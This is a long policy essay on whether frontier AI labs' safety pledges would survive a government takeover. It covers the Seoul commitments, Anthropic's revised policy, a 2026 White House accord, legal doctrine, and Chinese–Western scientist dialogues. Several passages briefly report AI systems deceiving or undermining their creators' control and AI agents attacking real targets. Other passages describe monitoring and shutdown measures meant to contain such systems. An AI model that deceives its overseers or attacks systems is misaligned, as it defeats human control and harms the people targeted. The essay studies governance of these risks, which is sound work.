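In February 2026, Anthropic released a third version of the policy without that pledge. The new version instead makes recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic explicitly does not commit to following alone. The company now promises only to consider a pause, under conditions that depend partly on its competitors. Anthropic argued that if one developer stops while less careful ones continue, the less careful ones will set the pace and the world may end up less safe.

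This is a serious argument, because a pause by one company does little to reduce a danger that others are also creating. But a pledge that depends on competitors gives those competitors no reason to stop. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The Institute's report finds similar changes at other companies: OpenAI has allowed itself to adjust its requirements according to what competitors do, Google DeepMind has in effect abandoned the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and Meta has weakened its own.

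It is unclear whether Anthropic broke the Seoul commitments. On a strict reading it did, because the promise not to develop a model whose risks are too high has no exception for companies with reckless competitors. But the clause that lets approaches evolve covers all eight paragraphs, including the one with that promise, and Anthropic published its reasons. On this second reading, a company can give up the most important commitment and still comply with the document as a whole.

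The new policy appeared in the same month as the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic, but the ultimatum was about other limits, and there is no public evidence that the Pentagon had asked for this change. Anthropic gave up a pledge that competition had made harder to keep. A government that took over a frontier lab today would therefore inherit weaker promises than the lab made in 2024. If it merged all the American labs, it would remove the domestic competitors that these conditions refer to, but it could still cite China as a reason not to pause.

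### Signatories close to a state

The Technology Innovation Institute belongs to Abu Dhabi's government and develops the Falcon models, which it releases openly. G42, an Abu Dhabi company, has both private and state investors. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates and a brother of its president.

The Technology Innovation Institute's chief executive welcomed the commitments in 2024, but the institute had not published a framework by December 2025. G42 published one by the deadline, and its score of 24% was the third highest, ahead of Meta, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. G42 promised annual external audits of whether it was following the framework, reports to its leadership at least every six months, and a way for employees to raise concerns anonymously. It also promised to share information about threats with other companies,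 and to give more detailed information to the UAE government, which is closely tied to G42's chairman and some of its investors.

There are two reasons not to make too much of G42's score. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI, which did the scoring, had helped G42 write the framework. They also point out that a company with less capable models may find it easier to publish ambitious promises, because it is under less pressure to act on them. G42 can promise an annual audit, for example, without spending anything until it has to hire the auditor.

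The three Chinese signatories are private companies, although Zhipu, now called Z.ai, has investment from local state funds and, according to MLex, from Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi. None of the three had published a framework by the end of 2025. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought Zhipu's grade mostly reflected Chinese regulation, and that leaving everything to the government was "complete passivity". The rules they had in mind require companies to remove unlawful content and report it to the authorities, which has little to do with catastrophic risk.

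Zhipu has still engaged with the subject. Unlike Mistral and xAI, it answered the Institute's survey. Its chief executive, Peng Zhang, also signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. No other leader of the nine companies in the index had signed it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) reports that Chinese companies have also signed a separate safety commitment organised by their own industry alliance, so companies without a Seoul framework may still have made safety commitments.

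### What twenty signatories can prove

Ten of the thirteen North American and European companies published a framework. If the two Abu Dhabi organisations and the three private Chinese companies are counted as state-linked, only one of those five published a framework, compared with eleven of the other fifteen. This difference is suggestive at best, because if twelve frameworks were distributed at random among the twenty signatories, a given group of five would receive one or none about 6% of the time. It also depends on counting the Chinese companies as state-linked. If only the Abu Dhabi organisations are counted, the comparison is one of two against eleven of eighteen, and the state-linked group would have the higher rate if the Technology Innovation Institute published a framework.

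The groups also differ in ways unrelated to ownership. Most of the companies with frameworks are American, and California law now requires large frontier developers to publish one, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Many of these companies also sell to European customers, and European law gives them another reason to write a framework. Zhipu mainly answers to regulators in Beijing, who ask for different things.

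A more basic limitation of the sample is that no signatory has passed from private to state control since signing, so the record contains no example of a new government owner deciding whether to keep a company's commitments. The Technology Innovation Institute already belonged to a government when it signed, and G42 already had ties to one.

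## Whether a company's pledge binds a state that takes it over

A frontier lab's safety pledge probably wouldn't bind a government that took over the lab, unless the government adopted the pledge. The lab's contracts would be more likely to survive, depending on what the government bought. The Seoul signatories offer no example of such a takeover, so the best guides are the law and some older cases from outside AI.

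### Pledges and contracts

In American and English law, a contract normally requires each side to give or promise something in exchange for what it gets. The Seoul signatories made their promises to the world at large, and nobody promised them anything in return. They also called the commitments voluntary, which suggests they didn't intend to create legal duties. A member of the public who sued OpenAI for breaking its commitments would almost certainly lose.

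A pledge can still have some legal effect. American courts sometimes enforce a promise made for nothing in return if someone reasonably relied on it and was harmed as a result. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against a company that deceives its customers, for instance by advertising safety tests it doesn't run. But the Commission has no practical way to police another part of the federal government, so this protection would probably disappear if the lab became a federal agency.

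Some safety cooperation rests on signed agreements. OpenAI has agreements with METR and three other organisations that test its models, and the members of the Frontier Model Forum have one on sharing information. A change of owner could affect these agreements in very different ways.

### Buying the shares or buying the assets

If a government buys a company's shares, the company remains the same legal person and keeps its contracts, so OpenAI would still owe METR whatever it owed before the purchase. But some contracts let one side leave if the other's owner changes, and the government could tell the company to end an agreement as soon as its terms allowed. METR also couldn't normally sue the government if OpenAI broke a contract, because a shareholder is not a party to the company's contracts.

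A government could instead buy the lab's assets, such as its models, chips and buildings, and hire its staff. It would then generally take on only the contracts it chose. The old company would keep its other duties but would no longer have the models it needed to perform them. American courts make exceptions, for example when a sale is in effect a merger. A legislature that took over the lab by statute could specify which duties passed to the new owner.

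When the British government rescued Rolls-Royce in 1971, it bought the company's assets. Three years earlier, Rolls-Royce had agreed to supply the American manufacturer Lockheed with RB211 engines for a new airliner, the TriStar, at a fixed price. The engine cost far more to develop than expected. On February 4, 1971, the company went into receivership, meaning an outside accountant ran it for its creditors.

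The government needed Rolls-Royce's engines for its military aircraft, so it set up a state-owned company to buy the engine business. The new company did not take on the Lockheed contract. Lockheed had a claim against an insolvent firm, and nobody was obliged to deliver the engine its airliner was designed around. Lockheed agreed to a new contract that raised the price by about £110,000 per engine and cancelled the penalties for late delivery. The deal also depended on the US government guaranteeing loans to Lockheed, which the Senate approved by a single vote that August.

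Much the same Rolls-Royce workforce went on to build the same engine, but its new employer had no duty to honour the old price. Lockheed got its engines because both sides badly needed a deal. If a government bought Anthropic's assets, an evaluator such as METR would be in a weaker position because it could offer the new owner little except credibility. An important difference is that Rolls-Royce was insolvent, whereas a healthy lab that sold its assets would have plenty of money to compensate the people whose contracts it could no longer perform.

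### When the government breaks its own contract

If a federal agency took over a lab and accepted its agreement with METR, METR could sue the agency for breaking it, but the government would have a defence that private companies lack. Under the sovereign acts doctrine, the United States is not liable for breaking a contract when a general public measure prevents it from performing. In the standard example, a 1925 case, a man had bought silk from the Army, and a government embargo on rail shipments delayed delivery until the price had fallen. The Supreme Court denied him compensation because the embargo was a general measure unrelated to his contract.

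The Court limited the defence in *United States v. Winstar* (1996). During the savings bank crisis of the 1980s, federal regulators persuaded healthy banks to buy failing ones, and in return let the buyers count "goodwill", an accounting item with no cash behind it, towards the capital they had to hold. Congress ended this treatment in 1989, which left several buyers below the legal minimum. Three of them sued, and the Court ruled seven to two that the government had broken its contracts.

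In the leading opinion, Justice David Souter treated the regulators' promise as a kind of insurance. Congress could still change the law, but the government had agreed to bear the cost if it did. He also rejected the sovereign acts defence, because the 1989 law was meant in large part to free the government from its own contracts.

By this reasoning, a general law that classified all frontier models might excuse a state-owned lab from letting METR's staff in, but a law aimed mainly at removing outside evaluators probably would not. Even if METR won in court, it might gain little, because when the government breaks a contract, courts usually award money rather than order it to perform. An evaluator that lost access to a model might struggle to show any financial loss.

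### Whose conduct counts as the state's

Other governments would care more about international law. *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) contains the rules on attribution, which determine whose conduct counts as a state's. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, wrote its articles. They are not a treaty, but international courts rely on them heavily. Four of the articles matter most for a frontier lab.

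Under Article 4, a state is responsible for everything its organs do in their official capacity. A merged AI project inside the Department of Energy would be an organ, so even its commercial dealings would count as acts of the United States.

Article 5 covers bodies that are not state organs but have some governmental powers by law. If a private railway company has its own police, the state is responsible for their arrests but not for the company's ticket sales. Similarly, if Congress authorised a private lab to inspect its competitors' models, the United States would be responsible for the inspections but not for the lab's chatbot business.

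Article 8 covers people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. Courts have set a demanding test for control. In 1986, the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed and equipped the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but it refused to treat all of their conduct as American without proof that the United States had controlled the particular operations.

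Ownership alone is not enough either. Bekker (2023), in *State responsibility for acts of SOEs*, quotes a UN definition of state-owned enterprises that includes companies in which the government has a "significant minority" interest. A lab could meet that definition without its acts counting as the state's under international law. For example, a tribunal that heard American claims against Iran did not hold Iran responsible when its national oil company effectively seized some property, because nobody had proved that Iran used its ownership to order the seizure. The tribunal did hold Iran responsible in cases with evidence of such orders.

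Finally, under Article 11, a state answers for private conduct that it "acknowledges and adopts" as its own, but not for conduct it only approves of in general terms. After militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran's leaders endorsed the occupation and decided to continue it. The International Court of Justice held that this decision made the occupation an act of the Iranian state.

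### Why the state doesn't inherit the promise

All four articles concern conduct and don't make a company's earlier promises binding on the state. An act is wrongful under the articles only if it is attributable to a state and breaches one of that state's international obligations. Under Article 13, the state must already have the obligation when the act occurs. The International Law Commission (2001) explains in its commentary that the articles don't determine which obligations a state has. Those come from treaties, custom and other sources.

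Suppose OpenAI has promised not to train a model above a certain risk threshold, and the US government then absorbs the company and trains such a model. Under Article 4, the training is an act of the United States. But the United States never made the promise, and OpenAI's promise was not an obligation under international law, so other countries could not claim a breach on that basis.

In a 1956 arbitration between France and Greece, a tribunal held Greece liable for Crete's breach of a lighthouse concession agreement. Crete had broken the agreement while it was an autonomous part of the Ottoman Empire. The tribunal held Greece liable partly because it had endorsed the breach and continued it after acquiring the island. That case involved a binding agreement and a transfer of territory, whereas the Seoul commitments were never legally binding.

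A takeover would, however, make the state responsible for more of what the lab did. Suppose a private lab's AI agents, like those that attacked real targets in 2026, broke into a foreign ministry's computers. The US government would not automatically be responsible, though it might be if it had failed to take steps that international law required. If the lab were a state organ, the intrusion could count as an act of the United States. Under Article 7, the government couldn't avoid responsibility by showing that the lab's staff had ignored their instructions. Governments could still dispute whether the intrusion broke international law, because they disagree about how the rules on sovereignty apply to computer networks.

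### The Nuclear Tests cases

A state can also bind itself through a public statement. In 1973, Australia and New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice to stop France from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over the South Pacific. In a series of statements in 1974, the French president and his foreign and defence ministers said that testing would move underground after that summer's tests.

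In its *Nuclear Tests* judgments of December 1974, the Court held that these statements, taken together, legally bound France. For the statements to be binding, no other country had to accept them or offer anything in return. Since France now had a duty to stop, the Court found nothing left to decide and never ruled on whether the tests had been lawful.

The International Law Commission (2006) later drew up ten guiding principles from this and similar cases. A declaration binds a state only if the state makes it publicly, shows that it means to be bound, and uses clear and specific terms. Presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers can make one by virtue of their office, and a government can authorise other officials to do so in their own field. A declaration can be spoken or written, and if its scope is in doubt, it must be read narrowly.

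Many public remarks don't meet these conditions. Mali's president once told a journalist that his government would accept an African commission's ruling on a disputed border even if the line ran through his capital. In 1986, the Court found that he had not meant to create a legal duty. The Court also read France's promise narrowly in 1995, when France announced more underground tests and New Zealand tried to reopen its case. The Court refused because the promise had covered only atmospheric tests.

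### What a government would have to say

If a president told reporters that a newly nationalized lab would "stand by its commitments", the statement would probably bind nobody. When the British and South Korean governments announced the Seoul commitments in 2024, they presented them as the companies' promises, so the announcement didn't bind either government.

Even a formal declaration that repeated the Seoul text might oblige a government to do little, because that text lets companies set their own risk thresholds and change their approach. On a narrow reading, the declaration might require the government to publish a safety framework and explain any changes, but not to stop training a particular model.

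For a state to take on a firmer duty, its head of government or foreign minister would have to declare a commitment to other states not to train or deploy certain models in any laboratory the state owns or controls. The declaration would need to define the dangerous capabilities and how to measure them. It should also cover secret models explicitly, because a court reading it narrowly might otherwise exclude them.

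The government could later withdraw the declaration, but not arbitrarily. The Commission would look at any terms for withdrawal, how far other states had relied on the promise, and whether circumstances had fundamentally changed. If China had slowed its own programme because of an American declaration, the United States would find it harder to justify withdrawing. It might argue that a rival's breakthrough had fundamentally changed the circumstances, but international law strictly limits that argument.

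A court probably wouldn't settle the matter. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if both states accept its jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s, and China has none in force. An injured state could protest, or suspend some of its own obligations towards the United States in proportion to the harm.

### Promises made to the government

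The White House accord of September 29, 2026, formally titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", raises a different problem, because the government that might take over the labs helped arrange it. According to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*, President Trump signed it alongside Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI.

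The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the text. Each company agrees to four layers of control:

- It monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, and makes sure they don't hack into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
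- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agree to meet and develop common standards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord is not a law, appoints no common government auditor and prescribes no single testing method. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, also describes it as voluntary.

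Trump signed, but only the companies promised to do anything, so his signature is very unlikely to count as a declaration that binds the United States towards other countries. It is also unclear who the companies made their promise to. They wrote about building trust with customers and the public, and the government gave them nothing definite in return.

Anthropic's promises of June 2026 look more like a bargain, since the Commerce Secretary presented them as the condition for lifting export controls. In private law, a debt normally ends when the debtor and the creditor become the same person. If the government took over Anthropic completely, these promises would likewise become instructions within one organisation, and the government could cancel them without anyone else's consent.

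Some of the accord's four layers would survive a takeover better than others. A government project could keep the monitoring and the internal team. Outside audits could continue, but the auditor would have to be independent of the government as well as the lab. Congress's own auditors might be able to do the work if they had the technical skill and the necessary clearances. The fourth layer would disappear if the lab became part of a government department, because departments don't have boards of directors. It could survive in a government-owned corporation, although the government would probably choose the directors.

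If the state took only a minority stake, all four layers could continue much as before. If it took over one of the six companies, the other five would still have made their promises to the public, but they would have to decide whether to let the state's lab help write their common standards.

### Would state laws still apply?

California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. They can change the framework if they publish their reasons.

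A federal takeover could remove that duty. Since *McCulloch v. Maryland* in 1819, the Supreme Court has held that states can't control the operations of the federal government. A state can regulate a federal agency only if Congress clearly allows it, so California almost certainly couldn't fine a lab that had become a federal agency. In 1988, the Court indicated that the same protection covers a federally owned nuclear plant run by a private contractor, which is close to the Los Alamos arrangement. A lab would normally still have to obey SB 53 if it merely sold services to the government or if the government held a small stake in it.

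Congress could preserve the duty by writing it into the law that authorised the takeover. The accord's signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If Congress codified the duty before a takeover and explicitly covered government laboratories, the new owner would need another act of Congress to be released from it.

### A pledge without legal force

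A pledge may still influence a government even if nobody can enforce it in court. Zuckerberg called the White House accord "a significant positive step" that should give people more confidence in each lab's technology. On this view, published promises give employees, legislators and foreign governments a standard for judging the lab's new owner. A government that abandoned them might have to explain why, and might lose researchers who had joined the lab because of them.

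The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 shows how a pledge can influence a state without being legally binding. The United States, the Soviet Union and 33 other countries signed it but chose not to make it a treaty. It included promises to respect human rights. Soviet dissidents formed a group in Moscow to record violations, and Western governments raised the group's findings at later conferences. Many historians believe this helped weaken Soviet rule.

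Sceptics can use the same example, because Soviet authorities imprisoned several of the Moscow group's members and it had to disband in 1982. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the White House accord's terms as an invitation to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". The labs have also weakened several earlier pledges while still under private control, with little visible consequence. A government that considered AI essential to national defence might feel even less pressure to keep them.

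The sceptics' case is stronger for a classified project. The Moscow dissidents could observe the abuses they reported, and foreign journalists could publish their accounts. A researcher with a security clearance who saw a secret model cross a published threshold could tell an inspector general or the intelligence committees in Congress, but she could go to prison for telling the public.

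## Dialogues between Western and Chinese AI scientists

Since 2023, Western and Chinese researchers have met five times to agree on which AI systems nobody should build and what governments should do about the dangers. Scientists who sign a joint statement usually speak only for themselves, so a takeover of the labs would not raise the question of whether a new owner inherits their promises. Most of the researchers work at universities and research institutes, so they could still attend if the US government took over every American frontier lab, but they might know much less about what the labs were building.

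### Five meetings

The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio (Université de Montréal), Stuart Russell (Berkeley), and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang (both of Tsinghua University in Beijing) convened the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in October 2023. According to the series' web page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the Safe AI Forum supports the meetings and takes no money from corporate AI labs.

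A group of Chinese and Western AI scientists met at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, and published a statement on October 31, 2023, the day before Britain's AI Safety Summit opened. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) has the full text and 19 signatures. The signatories wanted governments to register powerful models, require independent audits of their developers, and ensure that the operator of any system that crossed a "red line" could shut down every copy at once. They also asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety.

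In Beijing in March 2024, a larger group proposed specific red lines. The group said that developers should not build systems that can seek power, deceive their creators, help make weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks, and that no system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance", in the wording quoted by Silicon UK. The next day the scientists presented the list to senior Chinese officials and company chiefs.

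In Venice that September, the scientists shifted their focus to institutions and called AI safety a "global public good". They wanted states to prepare jointly for AI emergencies, and researchers to find ways to verify safety claims made by developers and governments. Developers would have to show their own governments that their systems would not cross the Beijing red lines. In passages printed in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, the scientists suggested that countries could deny market access to anyone who ignored global standards.

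The July 2025 meeting in Shanghai was about deception by AI systems. The scientists wrote that some systems were already able and inclined to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. They asked for mandatory safety tests, red lines that an international body could help verify, and more work on systems designed to be safe from the start.

Western and Chinese AI scientists met again at the Royal Society in London in April 2026 and concentrated on misuse. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces their statement. The scientists predicted that within a year, groups and individuals with very few resources would gain some cyberattack capabilities that only states had previously had. They wanted the United States and China in particular to coordinate on prevention, and leading AI countries to share information about threats across borders. They also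 wanted governments and developers to agree on when to delay the release of a dangerous model, under "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone".

The London agenda would probably survive state control better than the Shanghai one. Governments that distrust each other can still agree that they don't want terrorists to have cyberweapons. A scientist at a state-owned lab could sign most of the London statement without embarrassing her employer, but if she signed the Shanghai statement, she might seem to admit that her government was losing control of its own AI.

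### Few participants come from the labs

IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists nobody working for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta among the signatories of the first four statements. Sam Bowman of Anthropic, the lead author of its report on testing OpenAI's models, signed in Venice and Shanghai. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI but runs a separate safety organisation, also signed in Shanghai.

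Chinese companies sent more senior people. The chief executive of Zhipu and the head of research at ByteDance signed in Beijing, Zhipu's chief scientist signed in Venice, and a co-founder of the developer StepFun signed in Shanghai. Even so, only two of the 32 Shanghai signatories, Bowman and the StepFun co-founder, worked for companies that train frontier models.

More lab employees sign statements when they don't have to travel. In 2025, staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines as individuals. Its supporters asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, and some of them had worked for the Chinese company Baidu, according to eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026*. But signing a petition doesn't give American and Chinese engineers a chance to question each other.

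### Other unofficial talks

Diplomats call talks between private experts "Track 2" and talks that mix private experts with officials "Track 1.5". IDAIS is mostly Track 2, although a Singaporean official signed the Venice statement.

The labs were more involved in some talks that they did not publicise. In January 2024 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere had sent people to two meetings in Geneva in 2023 with experts from Tsinghua and other state-backed Chinese institutions. The participants published no joint statement, so outsiders can't judge what the meetings achieved. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua have held talks on AI and national security since 2019. Their best-known product is a glossary to help each side understand what the other means by terms such as "human control".

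Singapore's government runs a more open exchange. *Strengthening global AI Safety* describes the government's 2025 conference, where more than 100 experts from 11 countries agreed on priorities for safety research. A second conference in May 2026 produced Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), whose contributors included people from Anthropic, Huawei, Alibaba, the Frontier Model Forum and Japan's AI institute. A list of research priorities is less ambitious than a ban on dangerous systems, which may be why companies and government bodies are more willing to add their names to it. AI Safety Connect, described in Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026), also brings officials, companies and academics together twice a year, at the AI summits and the UN General Assembly.

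### The Chinese companies' own commitments

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed safety commitments of their own. They included Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and DeepSeek, as well as the three Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul commitments or soon would. China Mobile and an AI subsidiary of China Telecom, both state-owned, signed too.

In the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024, English text), each participating company promised to appoint someone responsible for AI safety, have specialists attack its models before release, and protect its training data and computer systems. Each also promised to tell the public about its models' limits and to research risks such as uncontrollable AI agents.

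Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, found some identical language in the Seoul and Chinese commitments and thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one. But the Chinese companies promised only to set "realistic safety risk baselines" and, unlike the Seoul signatories, said nothing about stopping if a model became too dangerous. They were more specific about data security and promised safety measures for open-source releases, which matter more to Chinese developers. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive while Beijing was promoting AI to help the economy.

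The bigger difference is that bodies tied to the state organised the Chinese promises. The alliance takes guidance from China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and the ministry's research academy, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), announced the commitments. The alliance had already drafted an industry pledge in 2019, which New America's *Translation* (2019) made available in English. Singer says the alliance's work in those years laid the foundation for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A voluntary promise in China can therefore be an early draft of a law, and a company that ignores it may be ignoring the body that will later regulate it.

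CAICT's president and several partner institutions released an expanded framework in Shanghai on July 26, 2025. According to the Chinese site Secrss (2025), it added clauses on international cooperation and the risks of frontier AI. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that DeepSeek was absent from this second round. That may mean little, because DeepSeek had signed the original commitments and CAICT presented the framework as building on them.

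AI Frontiers also reports that the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a detailed process for managing frontier risks that month, along with the results of its own risk tests. The laboratory wrote the process with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation. A laboratory with state backing can therefore publish this kind of document.

### Did governments listen?

The organisers say Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" for the red lines at the Beijing meeting in March 2024. Four months later, the Communist Party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets national priorities, called for oversight systems to ensure AI safety. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* explains that the Party grouped AI safety with biological security and natural disasters. *AI Safety in China #19* reports that Chinese government plans for public safety and emergencies also mentioned AI safety in early 2025.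 The scientists in Venice had asked for emergency planning a few months earlier.

This sequence is suggestive, but nobody has produced a document or an official's account linking the statements to the decisions. Chinese officials were also using similar language before the dialogues began. In July 2023, three months before the scientists at Ditchley asked for a way to shut systems down, China's ambassador to the UN, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments" (quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026)).

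The July 2025 dates are even weaker evidence of cause and effect. Two CAICT officials signed the IDAIS statement in Shanghai, where the meeting ended on July 25, and their academy released its expanded commitments the next day. CAICT had presumably finished drafting them by then. More likely, the same people had been discussing the same ideas in both settings for months, and the officials may also have influenced the scientists.

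Chinese participants had access to power. Fu Ying, who signed three of the statements, is a former vice foreign minister. But officials can welcome a safety statement for reasons other than concern about safety. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment (2025) think Beijing supports China's counterpart to the AI institutes mainly because it wants to take part in global AI affairs.

In September 2026, a Chinese regulator warned about loss of control and biological risks, and a standards committee issued a new safety framework shortly before President Xi met President Trump (Concordia AI). The London scientists' statement had covered both risks in April, but AI agents had since attacked real targets, and those attacks probably got more attention from regulators than the statement did.

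There is less evidence that Western governments took the scientists' advice. Five months after the London group asked for a legal compact, the White House announced a voluntary accord. In October, Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and about 400 other researchers again argued that voluntary promises were not enough, and called for an international body to oversee how developers contain dangerous models (*Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*, 2026).

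### Governments already limit contact

A government can limit its scientists' travel without owning the labs they work for. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs, including those at private companies, to avoid visiting the United States. Officials worried that travellers might reveal secrets, or that the Americans might detain an executive to use as a bargaining chip. Anyone who still went was supposed to report the trip beforehand and brief officials afterwards. These instructions were guidance rather than a published law.

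IDAIS has never met in the United States, so its Chinese participants have not had to go against the advice to avoid travelling there. It would matter more to an engineer who wanted to visit Anthropic's offices.

The American rules apply to people with security clearances, including employees of private contractors. A 2017 directive from the Director of National Intelligence requires them to report foreign travel, normally getting approval first, and to report continuing close relationships with foreign nationals. A single conversation at a conference usually doesn't count, but a friendship that develops over several conferences may. Much of the purpose of holding a series of dialogues is for participants to get to know each other over time.

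There are reasons for these rules. In June 2026, according to The American Conservative, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that Chinese military intelligence was posing as recruiters online to approach people with access to classified information. A researcher who knew how a classified model worked would be an obvious target at a meeting in Shanghai.

The Trump administration has also restricted contact with allies. Until October 11, 2026, it blocked private American labs from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models for safety tests.

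### When a participant becomes an official

If the US government held a minority stake in Anthropic, Bowman could probably still attend a meeting in Shanghai, as he did in 2025. If he worked under a classified contract, he would need to report the trip and might not get permission. If he became a federal employee, his superiors could also decide whether he spoke for the United States, for his laboratory or only for himself.

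The organisers currently invite whomever they find useful. A government would choose its own delegation, and might send a diplomat it trusted to keep to the agreed position rather than a scientist who understood the model. Congress could also forbid the contact. Since 2011 it has barred NASA from using its funds for bilateral cooperation with China unless the agency gets special approval. In 2013, NASA officials applied the rule too broadly and turned Chinese astronomers away from an international conference on distant planets. They reversed the decision after other scientists protested.

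An official also has less freedom in what she signs. NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*, which Yao signed alongside Western specialists, says that signatories' affiliations "do not imply institutional endorsement". Foreign governments might not believe such a disclaimer from the head of a state AI project, even though a scientist's signature probably would not legally bind the United States. Her government would therefore want to approve the text, and its lawyers would probably remove anything that sounded like a concession.

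Under state control, scientists would probably find private doubts the hardest thing to share. A company scientist can tell a Chinese colleague over dinner that she doesn't trust her own lab's safety tests, provided she reveals no trade secrets. If she worked at a classified laboratory, the same remark could reveal a weakness in a system her government used for defence, and she could lose her clearance or be prosecuted. She might also suspect that her Chinese colleague would have to report the conversation.

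Professors would still be free to speak, but they would have less information to share. Developers and outside testers had published results showing that AI systems were finding flaws in every major operating system, so the London scientists could warn about those findings. If that research became classified, professors would have to rely on older or weaker models, and the people who knew about the newest ones could not join the discussion.

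Governments can be involved in a scientific report without controlling its text. For the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the European Union each nominated an adviser, but independent experts had full discretion over the content. This arrangement works well for reviewing published evidence, but it would be harder to apply to secret models, because a government would first have to decide what the experts could see.

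### Were the Chinese participants ever independent?

A skeptic could argue that these losses are exaggerated because the Chinese side was never fully private. Tsinghua is a public university, the Shanghai AI Laboratory has state backing, and CAICT belongs to a ministry. Chinese participants nevertheless signed statements calling for independent audits and limits on the most advanced systems. If the talks were useful even though the Chinese participants answered to a government, they could presumably remain useful if the Americans did too.

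Officials also have a direct role in policy that professors lack. A CAICT director who agrees that AI deception is dangerous can work on the rules for Chinese companies, whereas Russell, at Berkeley, can only try to persuade others. A dialogue between state laboratories might produce fewer public statements and more decisions.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the presence of state employees makes a dialogue worthless. It is less convincing about candour, because outsiders can't tell what the Chinese participants left unsaid. In July 2026, leaders of Chinese labs told foreign visitors that the government had not pressed them to stop releasing their models openly. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) notes that Beijing was reportedly considering export restrictions on advanced models at the time. The lab leaders may not have known this, or they may have been unable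 to mention it. A visitor could not easily tell which, and a Chinese scientist would have the same difficulty when talking to an American from a state-run lab.

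## Pugwash and unofficial contact between Cold War scientists

Soviet scientists met Western colleagues during the Cold War, most famously at the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957. These Soviet scientists worked for the state, and some had helped build its nuclear weapons. The Communist Party decided which of them could travel and gave them written instructions, but they still brought home ideas that their leaders took seriously. State control of a science therefore doesn't rule out useful unofficial contact, although historians disagree about how much the meetings changed what governments did.

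### From a manifesto to a conference

On July 9, 1955, the philosopher Bertrand Russell read a statement to the press in London. It warned that a war with hydrogen bombs could end the human race and asked scientists to meet and discuss how to prevent one. Eleven people had signed it, most of them Nobel laureates, including Albert Einstein, who signed shortly before he died that April.

Only one signatory, the Polish physicist Leopold Infeld, came from a communist country. Russell had sent a draft to a Soviet physicist, Dmitri Skobeltsyn. *Party, Peers, Publicity* (Lüscher, 2020) reports that Skobeltsyn, in a reply approved by the Party leadership, asked for a meeting to edit the text. That meeting never happened, and no Soviet scientist signed.

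Russell planned the scientists' conference for New Delhi but cancelled it after the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising of 1956. Cyrus Eaton, a rich industrialist, then paid for a meeting in his birthplace, the village of Pugwash in Nova Scotia. Twenty-two scientists from ten countries met there in July 1957, including three from the Soviet Union and one from China.

About 70% of the participants were physicists. Joseph Rotblat, one of the organisers, recalls in *The Early Days of Pugwash* (2001) that "a number" had worked on the Manhattan Project, but gives no figure. At least five had: Rotblat himself, Leo Szilard, Eugene Rabinowitch, Victor Weisskopf and Mark Oliphant. Rotblat had thought the meeting would probably break up in disagreement. He credits its success partly to the participants already knowing and trusting each other's research. They agreed to keep meeting as individuals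 who represented nobody else, and to keep reporters out of most sessions.

### How the Soviet delegations worked

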